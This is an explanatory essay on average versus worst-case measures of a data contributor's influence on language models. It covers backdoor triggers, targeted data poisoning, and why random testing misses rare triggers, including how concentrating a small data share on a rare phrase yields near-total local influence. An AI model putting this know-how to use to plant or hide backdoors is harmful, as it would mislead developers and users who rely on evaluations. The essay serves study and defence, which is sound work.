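# Average and worst-case measures of a data contributor's influence on a trained model

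## Two ways to measure a contributor's influence

A language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of documents, which come from contributors such as newspapers, forum users, encyclopaedia editors and companies that sell data. Each contributor has some influence on the model's outputs. Researchers in the field of data attribution try to measure this influence, for purposes such as finding faulty documents and paying the owners of useful ones. The size of the influence depends heavily on which outputs they examine.

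Suppose a contributor supplies one in every ten thousand training documents. The trained model answers ordinary questions almost exactly as it would have without those documents, but its answer changes completely when a question contains one particular rare phrase. This contributor's influence is close to zero when averaged over the questions people usually ask, but as large as possible on a question containing the rare phrase.

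### Comparing two training runs

Both measures are based on comparing how two models respond to the same input. One model is trained on all the data, and the other is trained in the same way but without the contributor's documents. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of a training example as some measurement on the model trained with it, minus the same measurement on the model trained without it. The definition extends directly to groups of examples, including everything one contributor sends.

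Researchers sometimes make this comparison directly, by training both models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), once with and once without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They concluded that a model had learned the construction or fact from those sentences if the model trained with them gave a correct test sentence a higher probability than all of its faulty versions, and the model trained without them did not. Doing this for every document in a large corpus would require one training run per document, which is far too much computation. Most published influence figures are therefore estimates computed from a model that has already been trained. The definitions below concern the quantity being estimated.

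A language model does not usually have one fixed answer to an input. It assigns probabilities to many possible answers and draws one of them, so the comparison is between two probability distributions and needs a distance between them. The total variation distance adds up the differences in probability over all answers, ignoring their sign, and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y with the contributor's data, and q(y) is its probability without it. Suppose someone asks whether a restaurant is worth visiting, and the model can answer only yes or no. Without the contributor's data, it answers yes with probability 0.70 and no with probability 0.30. With the data, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. Each probability changes by 0.15, so the sum is 0.30 and the distance is half that, 0.15. The distance would be 0 if the two distributions were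 the same and 1 if they had no answer in common. It also equals the largest change in the probability of any set of answers, so a distance of 0.15 guarantees that the probability of any kind of answer, however defined, has changed by at most 15 percentage points.

### Average and pointwise influence

The shift at an input is the total variation distance between the two models' output distributions on that input. Pointwise influence is the shift on one specified input. Average influence is the shift averaged over inputs drawn from a stated distribution of typical use, so common inputs count more than rare ones.

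If the rare phrase in the opening case occurs in one question per million, and the shift is 1 on those questions and 0 on all others, the average influence is 0.000001, but the pointwise influence on a question with the phrase is 1. A cap on average influence can therefore allow large shifts on a few inputs. An average of 0.001 could mean a shift of 0.001 on every input or a complete change of answer on one input in a thousand. A pointwise bound limits the shift on every input, including inputs that no one is likely to type.

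The rare phrase here is a trigger, a feature of the input that switches on a behaviour the model learned from a few training examples. Triggers are often rare, which keeps ordinary users from setting them off by accident. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that standard evaluations can fail to detect backdoors for this reason.

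Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with as few as 250 documents, but influence can also be concentrated on a few inputs without anyone planning it. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million news documents, and compared the models that had seen a given document with those that had not. For most held-out texts, no single training document noticeably changed how well the models predicted the text. For a small number of texts, one or a few documents had a strong influence. In one pair, the training document and the held-out text were identical, and training on the document raised the models' next-token accuracy on the text by about 38 percentage points.

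### What the comparison leaves open

Comparing models trained with and without a contributor's data only partly defines influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence figure depends on the behaviour one measures, the change one makes to the training data, and the process that turns this change into a new model. They tested this on a simple image classifier for which they could compute the relevant quantities accurately. Changing any of the three could change the ranking of training examples by influence. For instance, removing an example and giving it extra weight led to different rankings. Two people can therefore measure influence correctly and get different results. For contributors, the choices that matter most are the baseline, the distance, the unit, the data that the contributor may send, the inputs that count, and the treatment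 of chance in training.

There are several ways to choose the baseline model, which is trained without the contributor's data. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) measures how far a model's output on a given prompt departs from that of a "safe" model, one that had no access to a particular copyrighted work. The safe model could be trained on everything except that work, on whichever half of the data does not contain it, or only on material older than it. These baselines can give different answers. For example, a model trained on half the data will differ from the full model for many reasons unrelated to the work.

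The choice of distance matters because total variation treats all changes of the same size alike. A rise in an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 counts the same as a rise from 0 to 0.01. This is awkward in an example from Vyas and colleagues, where a 1% loss of quality may be tolerable but a model that reproduces protected text 1% of the time probably is not. Their main measures use ratios of probabilities instead, and the strictest is infinite if a previously impossible answer becomes possible. The distance also depends on what counts as an answer. Over a long reply, small differences at each word can add up until the distance between whole replies is close to 1. Sorting the same replies into "recommends the restaurant" and "does not" may reduce the distance but cannot increase it.

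Measuring one document at a time can badly understate a contributor's influence. If someone sends the same article fifty times, removing one copy changes very little because the other forty-nine remain. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines how near-duplicates can similarly reduce the measured effect of a single document. Among the documents with near-duplicates in Zhang and colleagues' news data, those with more copies tended to have less individual influence (a correlation of −0.39). The right unit depends on the question. Vyas and colleagues choose the single work because copyright protects a particular expression and not an artist's style. If the question is what a person or organisation can do to a model, the unit has to be all of that contributor's documents together.

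One can measure the influence of the data that a contributor actually sent, or the largest influence of any data it could have sent. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes its own measure, which applies to a given part of a given training set, from privacy definitions that cover every possible pair of neighbouring data sets. A worst case only makes sense with limits on what the contributor may do. The usual limit is on the contributor's share of the training data, written α, or on the number of documents, but there can also be limits on content. For example, the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates control over training examples from control over their labels, since some attackers can submit an image but cannot decide how others will label it. Training examples that someone writes to change the model's behaviour in a way the developer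 did not intend are called poisoned data.

The choice of inputs alone can decide the result. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a group of volunteers who add material on animal welfare to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned a small model on 118 of the group's passages and 118 unrelated ones, and estimated the influence of each passage. On questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the group in each of five runs. On other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the ten did, which is what chance would give. Because the group supplied half of the fine-tuning passages, the experiment is weak evidence about contributors with small shares, but it shows how much an average depends on the questions included. It also matters whether an input is one prompt or a whole series. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025)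 points out that the guarantee of Vyas and colleagues covers a single prompt, not many prompts together.

Finally, training is random. Two runs on identical data produce different models because they start from different random settings and see the documents in a different order. Zhang and colleagues found that the noise in a single pair of runs is much larger than the effect of one document, so they trained hundreds of models. The simplest remedy is to define p(y) as the probability of answer y over the randomness in both training and sampling the answer. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that always says yes, and the other half produce one that always says no, whether or not the contributor takes part. A single run with the contributor and a single run without will often disagree completely. Over many runs, yes and no each have probability 0.5 with or without the contributor,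 so the shift is correctly 0.

This convention can miss large changes, though. Suppose that without the contributor every run produces a model that outputs yes half the time, and that the contributor's data turn this into the lottery just described. Every finished model is now different, but the shift is still 0. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found something similar in a small regression problem, where removing one training point moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. Panda and colleagues make a related point with two suspect data points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The expected gains are equal, but a developer who retrains once will usually benefit only from removing the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

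### When the contributor chooses the data

If the contributor may send anything within its share, it also matters whether it picks the data before or after it knows which input it wants to affect. This gives three quantities:

1. The fixed-data average. The contributor commits to one data set, and the shift is averaged over inputs. The quantity is the highest average that any single data set can reach.
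2. The tailored average. For each input separately, one finds the data set that shifts that input the most, and then averages these largest shifts over inputs.
3. The overall maximum. One picks the data set and the input together, to make a single shift as large as possible.

For example, a contributor to a model with three equally common inputs might be able to send either data set A, which mildly affects the model's behavior on two of the inputs, or data set B, which strongly affects its behavior on one.

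| Input | Shift with A | Shift with B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| x₃ | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The fixed-data average is 0.3, which the contributor reaches by sending B. The tailored average is 0.5, and the overall maximum is 0.9. The order is the same in every such table. On each input, the shift from any one data set is at most the largest shift any data set can cause, so the fixed-data average is at most the tailored average. An average is never more than the largest number in it, so the tailored average is at most the overall maximum.

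The gaps between these measures depend on the case. If x₃ is rare, one input in a thousand, and x₁ and x₂ share the rest equally, the fixed-data average and the tailored average are both about 0.30, while the overall maximum is still 0.9. Suppose instead that there are ten thousand equally common inputs and that, for each one, there is a data set that shifts that input by 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged. The fixed-data average is then only 0.00009, while the tailored average and the overall maximum are both 0.9.

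The tailored average is the natural quantity when the attacker cares about one input and nobody else knows which, even though no single training run produces it. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get their own application approved. The paper defines prediction stability through the probability that, for a random test input, some replacement of a limited fraction of the training data would change the prediction. The replacement may differ for each input. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) likewise defines robustness for a single example, then averages it over the distribution.

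The difference between (1) and (2) also appears in work on certificates. A certificate is a guarantee that the output on a given input will stay the same if an attacker changes up to some number of training examples. Certifying each input separately in effect lets the attacker make a different set of changes for every input, up to the full limit each time, as *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) explains. Under a collective certificate, the attacker must choose one set of changes for all inputs. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), for example, the attacker chooses one altered set of labels to make as many test predictions wrong as possible. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the collective version to text by treating the choice of the next token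 as classification. The collective certificate is the tighter of the two when the attacker has only one training set to corrupt.

The overall maximum is closely related to uniform stability, a concept from learning theory. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the uniform stability of a training method as the largest change in loss on any test point when one training example changes. This definition is stricter than (3) in one respect, because it also takes the worst case over everyone else's data, which the three quantities above hold fixed. Differential privacy also takes the worst case over those data. It is a property of randomised training that limits how much one unit of data can change the probability of any result.

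## The case for averaging over typical inputs

Most people who build or use a language model care how well it works over the whole range of things they ask it. Training likewise adjusts the model to reduce its average error over a very large collection of text. If a contributor's data change the answer to one question in a million, most users will never come across the change.

For a large service, average influence also measures how many answers a contributor changes. The total variation distance between two output distributions is the fraction of answers that differ when one pairs the two models' random draws as closely as possible. An average influence of 0.0001 therefore means that about 100,000 answers in a billion differ because of the contributor. If no changed answer does more than a fixed amount of harm, the expected total harm is at most 100,000 times that amount, whichever answers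 change.

### Estimating an average from a sample

Developers already measure average behaviour by sampling typical use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of how often models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave after release. The forecasts used ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, and the researchers made those for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes.

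A developer that had trained one model with a contributor's data and one without could estimate average influence in the same way, by averaging the shift over n randomly chosen prompts. Every shift lies between 0 and 1, so if the true average is m, the standard error of the estimate is at most √(m/n). With an average of 0.001 and a sample of 100,000 prompts, the standard error is at most 0.0001, a tenth of the average. The same sample reveals much less about the largest shift, since a trigger that occurs in one prompt per million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in it.

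The estimate holds only for the distribution that the prompts came from. Most of the GPT-5 experiments left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, so their results best represent the remaining conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reference distribution of prompts could change the estimated probability of the same rare behaviour in the same model by up to a factor of 100.

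### Why a cap on share limits the average

Averages are useful mainly because a developer can limit a contributor's average influence with a simple cap on how much data each contributor may supply. This is easiest to prove for an idealised learner that reproduces its training distribution exactly. Given an input, it produces each answer as often as that answer follows that input in the training data.

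Let P₀ be the distribution of everyone else's data, Q the distribution of the contributor's data, and α the contributor's share. The full training distribution is then the mixture

P = (1 − α)P₀ + αQ

Write P(x) for the frequency of input x in the whole training data, and P₀(x) and Q(x) for its frequency in the two parts. The contributor's local share, its fraction of the training data that bears on x, is

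w(x) = αQ(x) / P(x)

Among the training examples with input x, a fraction w(x) carry the contributor's answers and the rest carry other people's. The learner's output distribution is therefore

P(y|x) = (1 − w(x)) P₀(y|x) + w(x) Q(y|x)

With the contributor's data, the model's distribution over answers to input x is w(x)Q(y|x) + (1 − w(x))P₀(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the distribution of the contributor's answers, P₀(y|x) is the distribution of everyone else's, and w(x) is the weight on the contributor's. Without that data, it would be P₀(y|x). The two differ by w(x)(Q(y|x) − P₀(y|x)), so the shift at x, measured in total variation distance, is w(x) times the distance between Q(y|x) and P₀(y|x). That distance is at most 1, so the shift is at most w(x).

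In the earlier restaurant example, the probability of a recommendation fell from 0.70 to 0.55. This would happen if the contributor wrote 30% of the documents about the restaurant and recommended it in only 20% of them, while the other documents recommended it 70% of the time. The two rates differ by 0.5, and multiplying this by the contributor's 0.3 share gives the shift of 0.15.

The average of w(x) over inputs from the training distribution is easy to find, because P(x) cancels:

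Σ P(x) · αQ(x)/P(x) = α Σ Q(x) = α

A contributor can shift its local share between topics by choosing what to write about, but the average is always exactly α. Suppose it supplies 100 of a million documents, so α is 0.01%. If it spreads them evenly over all topics, its local share is 0.01% everywhere. If all 100 are on a topic that 900 other documents also cover, its local share is 10% on a thousandth of the inputs and zero on the rest, which again averages 0.01%.

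Typical users may resemble the other contributors more than the mixture, so the average under P₀ matters too. The mixture contains everyone else's data with weight 1 − α, so P(x) is at least (1 − α)P₀(x), and the ratio P₀(x)/P(x) is at most 1/(1 − α). The average local share under P₀ is then at most

α / (1 − α)

A finer argument lowers this to α itself, because w(x) rises less than in proportion to Q(x)/P₀(x). For small shares the difference is negligible.

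A limit on the average also limits how often large shifts can occur. By Markov's inequality, if shifts of t or more occurred on a fraction f of inputs, those inputs alone would contribute at least f × t to the average. Shifts of t or more can therefore occur on at most

α / ((1 − α)t)

of typical inputs. For a share of 0.01% and a shift of 50 percentage points, this is about 0.02% of inputs, or some 200,000 of a billion prompts.

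These bounds hold for every possible Q, so they limit the fixed-data average even when the contributor chooses its data carefully, but not the tailored average, for which the contributor may send different data for each input. Contributors who work together count as one contributor with their combined share.

The bound depends on how closely real use resembles the training data. If some inputs are up to c times as common in use as in everyone else's data, the bound for a contributor with a share α of the data rises to cα/(1 − α). A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, might receive questions about medicines fifty times as often as they occur in general web text. A contributor with a 0.01% share could then have an average influence of up to about 0.5% on that chatbot.

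A contributor's influence also depends on the learner. Real prompts rarely appear word for word in the training data, so a language model has to generalise from similar ones, and documents on one topic can affect answers on another. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), for instance, found that the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data depended on the size of the training set as well as on the poisoned fraction.

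### Corruption without a target

Learning theorists reached a similar conclusion for a different kind of learner. In 1985 Leslie Valiant began to study programs that learn to classify examples when an adversary has tampered with some of them. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li worked out how much tampering any such program can withstand. In their model, the adversary chooses each training example with probability η. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner succeeds if it rarely misclassifies new examples from the true distribution.

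They proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if η is less than ε/(1 + ε). As they put it more plainly, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% malicious examples. The proof describes two situations that the adversary can make look identical. Suppose a learner must tell edible plants from poisonous ones, and that one of two species, A and B, is edible and the other poisonous. The edible one makes up 10% of all edible plants, and the poisonous one 10% of all poisonous plants. The adversary adds examples of the poisonous species labeled as edible. When it supplies one in eleven of the examples labeled edible, A and B each make up one in eleven of them, whichever species is really edible. The adversary does the same with the examples labeled poisonous, so the learner can only guess which species is edible, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of plants of each kind.

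Kearns and Li also showed that learners can come close to this limit. With enough data, a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with the training examples has an error below ε whenever η is less than ε/4, although finding such a rule may take an extremely long time. For the finite classes of rules they studied, the best error anyone can guarantee therefore lies between η/(1 − η) and about 4η. The lower bound is the idealised learner's expression with η in place of α. Random labelling mistakes are much easier to tolerate, and for many classes of rules learners can cope with any rate below one half.

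*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares Kearns and Li's model with one that has a stronger adversary, who sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace. Kearns and Li's model is closer to a data contributor's position, because a contributor can add documents but cannot remove other people's.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, developed bounds of this kind for practical classifiers. An attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a fraction ε of the clean ones. The developer deletes outliers and then fits a classifier to the remaining data by minimising a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The average loss on new data is then at most about

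(average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss on any example that passes the outlier filter)

and one may calculate this sum for whichever classifier makes it smallest. The approximation requires that the clean training data represent new data well and that the filter does not delete much that matters. Here the cap on the number of poisoned examples limits one factor and the filter limits the other. Without a filter, a single poisoned example can sometimes change a classifier by an arbitrary amount.

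The strength of the guarantee varied widely between data sets. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter given the true centre of each class. With 30% poisoned data, they certified an error of at most 7% on images of the digits 1 and 7, and at most 10% on photographs of dogs and fish. When the filter estimated the centres from poisoned data, the same amount of poison could raise the error on the digits to 40%. On film reviews from the website IMDB, adding only 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even against the filter given the true centres.

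The film-review results are a reason not to rely on the idealised learner. Adding 3% to the clean data makes α/(1 − α) equal to 3%, so the idealised learner would change its answer on at most 3% of typical inputs. The real classifier's error rose by 11 percentage points, so it must have changed its answer on at least 11% of them.

The follow-up, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), suggests why. Suppose the learner picked the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data. The best classifier for the clean data makes at most one extra mistake per poisoned example, so the learner's choice cannot do much worse on the clean data. With 3% poison, its error on the clean training data would rise by at most 3 percentage points. Practical learners instead minimise a loss that can grow without limit as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong, so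 a few extreme examples can outweigh many ordinary ones. The usual training loss for language models also has no upper limit, so capping a contributor's share of the data does not by itself guarantee that these models will behave like a learner that only counts mistakes.

### Poison rate and perplexity in language models

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how the overall quality of language models falls as the poisoned fraction of their training data grows. They trained models of five sizes on web text, from 135 million parameters on 8.7 billion tokens to 1.29 billion parameters on 39.9 billion tokens. For each poison rate ε, they compared a poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule.

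The poison consisted of short dialogues between a user and an assistant. The user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times in a row, and the assistant replied with either random gibberish or a French translation of an English text. Halder and colleagues inserted these dialogues at random points among the clean documents until they made up the chosen fraction of tokens. The repeated character could serve as a trigger, but the main results concern only ordinary text the models had not seen in training.

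The measure of quality was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. The damage Δ is the relative increase in perplexity over the clean model, and it approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

The exponent a determines how much a tighter cap helps. If a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. If a is 2, it does a hundredth of the damage, and if a is 0.5, it still does almost a third.

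The exponent was close to 1 early in training, but as training continued it fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. For the larger models, reducing the poison rate therefore lowered the average damage more than proportionally, which supports relying on a cap. The evidence is weaker for small contributors, because Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than studies of targeted attacks do, and they expect a different exponent at very low rates.

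### Small losses and larger changes in output

Halder and colleagues also proved what the exponent should be if training is smooth. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the loss on clean data. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, which describes how steeply it rises as the parameters move away from θ₀. Finally, let g be the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and the clean loss at θ₀, which gives the direction and strength of the poison's pull. If the losses are smooth and θ₀ is a well-defined minimum, then for small ε the new parameters are

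θ₀ − ε H⁻¹g

plus terms of order ε². The parameters move in proportion to ε, but the loss on clean data rises only in proportion to ε². At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, so a small step in any direction barely raises one's height.

An example with a single parameter shows the difference. A learner estimates the mean of some numbers by minimising the squared error. The clean numbers average 0, and every poisoned number is 10. If 1% of the numbers are poisoned, the estimate moves to 0.1 and the average squared error on the clean numbers rises by 0.01. If 0.1% are poisoned, the estimate moves a tenth as far, to 0.01, but the error rises by only a hundredth as much, 0.0001.

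A single output usually changes in proportion to ε, as the parameters do, but the average loss does not. If f(θ) is the probability of a particular answer to a particular question, it changes by about −ε ∇f(θ₀)ᵀH⁻¹g. This is generally not zero, because θ₀ minimises the average loss and the gradient of f need not be zero there. The loss on individual inputs also changes in proportion to ε, falling slightly on some and rising slightly on others, but at the minimum these changes cancel in the average.

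A tiny increase in average loss can come with a larger average shift. If the clean model matches the clean data exactly, Pinsker's inequality limits the average shift per token to √(ln(1 + Δ)/2), where Δ is the fractional increase in perplexity. A 2% increase would allow an average shift of up to 0.10. Someone who wants to know how much a contributor changes a model's answers should measure the shift directly, since a small change in a benchmark score is weak evidence that the shift is small.

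If training were smooth, the exponent would be a whole number, and 2 at the clean minimum, but the experiments found fractional exponents. To explain them, Halder and colleagues solved a simpler regression model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. The learner limits the effect of extreme examples by clipping them at a threshold. A higher threshold preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence, so the best threshold depends on ε, and this dependence produces fractional exponents.

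The exponents also depend on how much data there is per parameter. In one version of the regression model, the exponent is 1 when data are plentiful and 0.5 when each parameter has only a few clean examples. In the second case, one poisoned example can outweigh all the clean examples for the same parameter, much as a contributor can have a high local share on a topic that few others cover. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time plays the role of the threshold in language models, because these models learn some features much later than others. Several of this explanation's assumptions remain untested.

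### Influence functions and the price of data

The same expression, H⁻¹ times a gradient, is the core of influence functions, a standard way to estimate influence without retraining the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a behaviour φ as

I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The rightmost term, the gradient of the loss L on z, gives the example's pull on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that pull into an estimated change in the parameters, and the gradient of φ converts that into a change in behaviour. The behaviour can be the loss on one test question or the total loss on thousands.

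The formula extends to a contributor by adding up the pulls of its documents. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), adding a group of examples to N existing ones moves the parameters by about −(1/N) H⁻¹ times the sum of their gradients. For a group of m documents, this equals −(m/N) H⁻¹ times their average gradient. Since m/N equals α/(1 − α), the estimated influence is again roughly proportional to the contributor's share α. The formula is a first approximation that leaves out a second-order term, which grows with the square of the group's combined pull. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adds that a single figure for a group can hide large differences between its members.

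Kowal and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer broad targets. Influence scores for a single test example tend to pick out training documents that share its wording, even when the question is about a general behaviour such as flattery. Their method instead measures influence on an internal feature of the model that represents the behaviour. Estimates also seem more reliable in aggregate than individually. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of influence functions against their retrained models and found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact in question.

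Data valuation uses such estimates to decide what a source of data is worth. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying sellers partly for how much their data improve a model, not only for the number of tokens. One part of its score takes φ to be the average loss over a validation set, then averages the resulting influence over the documents in the source. Suppose one document in a source of 1,000 changes the loss by 1 on one of 1,000 validation examples, and nothing else in the source has any effect. This part of the score is then one millionth. In practice, Xu and colleagues use at most five representative documents per source, so they might not examine that document.

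These averages are mostly reasonable for setting a price, because a buyer pays for general improvement. But they keep the sign of each change, so gains and losses cancel. A source that lowers the loss on medical questions by 0.2 and raises it by the same amount on equally common legal questions would have a value of zero, even though it affects both. Average influence, as defined here, avoids this problem because shifts are never negative.

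Xu and colleagues also use two methods that retrain a model on different combinations of sources. The simpler one measures how much the model's performance drops when a source is left out. Like removing single documents, this undervalues duplicates, so two sellers who offer the same useful data both appear worthless. The other method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a source's added value over all the orders in which the sources could be added. If the two sellers' shared data improve performance by 10 points, each seller adds 10 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each is credited with 5 points.

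The evidence for the whole scheme is thin so far. The tests used very small data sets and a simple classifier instead of a language model. In several subject areas, the influence scores tended to rank sources in the opposite order from their measured usefulness. A source's value also depends on what the buyer wants. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) calculates Shapley values for sources of human preference data, which developers use to train models to give better answers, and finds that these values vary with the criterion for a good answer.

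### No guarantee for a named input

None of these averages helps someone who cares about one particular question, such as a company that wants to know how a model describes its product. The bound for the idealised learner limits how many prompts can have a large shift, but it does not identify them. The only limit on the shift for a single input x is w(x), which equals 1 if nobody else has written anything relevant to x, even if the contributor's overall share is small.

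Proponents of averaging generally acknowledge that it can miss effects on rare or individual inputs. Kearns and Li note that a successful learner may in effect ignore very rare examples because they contribute so little to the total error. Steinhardt and colleagues restrict their guarantees to overall loss and treat attacks on individual examples as a separate problem that also has serious security consequences.

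## The case for the worst input

The bounds on average influence assume that inputs arrive by chance, in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. But people choose what they type. Someone who has planted a trigger can type it as often as they like, however rare it is in ordinary use, or put it on a web page or in an email that a model will later read. A shift that affects one typical question in a billion may therefore affect every question this person cares about.

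Wu and Hilton (2024) argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a model that performs well on average can still produce very bad outputs on very rare inputs, and that these inputs can become much more common when the model's use changes, especially if somebody changes it deliberately. The average bound cα/(1 − α) includes a factor c that adjusts for differences in use. If someone keeps repeating one rare prompt, c may be in the millions, and the bound is then above 1 and useless.

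Counting changed answers also works only if no single answer can do much more harm than the others. If a model manages a company's servers, one wrong answer in a billion could be a command that deletes the backups, which matters far more than misdating a film. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, mention self-driving cars and medical infrastructure as areas where even one failure can be unacceptable.

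Attackers also have a reason to keep their average influence low. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) distinguishes attacks meant to raise a classifier's overall loss from targeted attacks, which change the prediction on one test point while changing the overall loss as little as possible. A more successful targeted attack is therefore harder to detect from an average.

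Even an average over many targeted attacks can hide large differences between them. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on a classifier of small photographs. They altered 1% of the training images very slightly, without changing any labels, to make the classifier give one chosen photograph of an aeroplane a particular wrong label. They tried this for 100 photographs and all nine wrong labels, with eight training runs for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every run and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs. Photographs that a model trained on unaltered images classified inconsistently during training were generally easier to attack. Someone who wants to protect one photograph therefore needs the success rate of attacks on that photograph.

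### Concentrating a fixed share

A cap on a contributor's share cannot rule out such attacks. It fixes the average of the local share w(x), but the contributor decides where to spend it. Take the idealised learner again. If a contributor puts all its documents on a topic that makes up a fraction r of everyone else's data, its local share on that topic is

w = α / (α + (1 − α)r)

If α is 0.01%, the contributor supplies 100,000 documents in a training set of a billion. The contributor could spread them evenly over all topics, devote them all to a topic that makes up 1% of other people's data, or devote them all to a phrase that makes up one part in ten million of that data.

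| Placement of the documents | Local share there | Average local share, whole training data | Average local share, everyone else's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| On a topic with 1% of other data | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.0099% |
| On a phrase with one ten-millionth of other data | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

Only about 100 other documents contain the phrase, so the contributor's documents outnumber them a thousand to one. The average bound still holds in all three cases. If typical users resemble the other contributors, targeting the phrase instead of spreading documents evenly lowers the average local share a thousandfold, but raises the local share on the phrase almost ten-thousandfold. A developer who ranked the three strategies by their largest possible average influence would worry least about the last one.

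A tighter cap does not solve the problem, because no cap above zero limits the shift on every input. To keep the local share on this phrase below 10%, the developer could accept at most about 11 documents out of a billion from each contributor. If nobody else uses the phrase, a single document containing it gives its author a local share of 100%.

A contributor who repeats what everyone else writes has no effect, even when supplying 99.9% of the training data. A real language model might resist a single odd document because it generalises from the others, but this resistance can fail even when the odd documents are a very small share of the data, as Souly and colleagues showed by planting backdoors with 250 documents.

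### Why random tests miss rare triggers

If a set of inputs has probability p, then n independent random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt per billion and a million tests, this is about 99.9%. A tester would need about three billion prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger even once, and would then still have to notice that something was wrong with the answer.

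A large service reaches such numbers quickly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, the same trigger would have a 63% probability of turning up by chance on the first day and a 99.9% probability within a week.

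Researchers have looked for more efficient methods than random sampling. Wu and Hilton tested several by estimating the probability that a small language model would produce a particular token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and establishing them took about four billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling worked best. It steers the search towards inputs that seem likely to produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the steering. But as Parulekar and Liu point out, the search often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and the estimate is then zero. Their own method searches the model's internal activations instead of its inputs and breaks one very unlikely event into a series of likelier steps, but they too tested it only on small models.

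The problem is still open. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a sampler that produces realistic examples of a given rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes the model on those examples. That baseline is of little use when random sampling never produces the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the model shows a specified bad behaviour on each test query, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Extrapolating this way is useful when the worst queries are more extreme versions of ordinary ones, but a query with a backdoor trigger need not resemble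 ordinary queries. If the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent, the ten riskiest queries in a sample without it give no information about the backdoor.

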